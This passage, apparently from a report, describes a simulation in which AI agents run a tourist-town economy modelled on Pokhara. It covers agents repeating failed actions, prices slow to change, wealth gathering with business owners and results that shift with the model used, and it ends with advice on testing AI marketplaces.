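The agents were also bad at learning from failure. Their invitations to talk failed 94 to 97 percent of the time, mostly because the builders had limited the number of simultaneous conversations. The agents received a clear error message thousands of times and kept trying. The limit was artificial, but agents that a company runs unsupervised might also keep repeating a failed action.

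The experiment would be a poor forecast of Pokhara, because real shop owners would raise prices or hire more staff as tourists arrived. It does raise the possibility that a market run by AI agents would let money pile up with business owners. How general this is remains uncertain, because each tourism setting had at most nine runs, the town's menus were designed to make prices slow to change, and nobody tested whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would fix the problem. Switching from Qwen3.8-27B to gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, lowered the typical agent's wealth by 23 percent and more than doubled the failure rate of economic actions.

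This sensitivity to the model is a serious weakness in a simulation of people, because their behaviour doesn't depend on which model a researcher picked. In a study of AI agents, it is a finding about those models, though it may not hold for the next release. Real agents will also get instructions from their owners, and an owner who wants profit would probably tell the agent to adjust its prices. A company or regulator testing an AI marketplace would therefore need to use the same models, instructions, tools and spending limits as the marketplace itself, and repeat the test whenever any of them changes.
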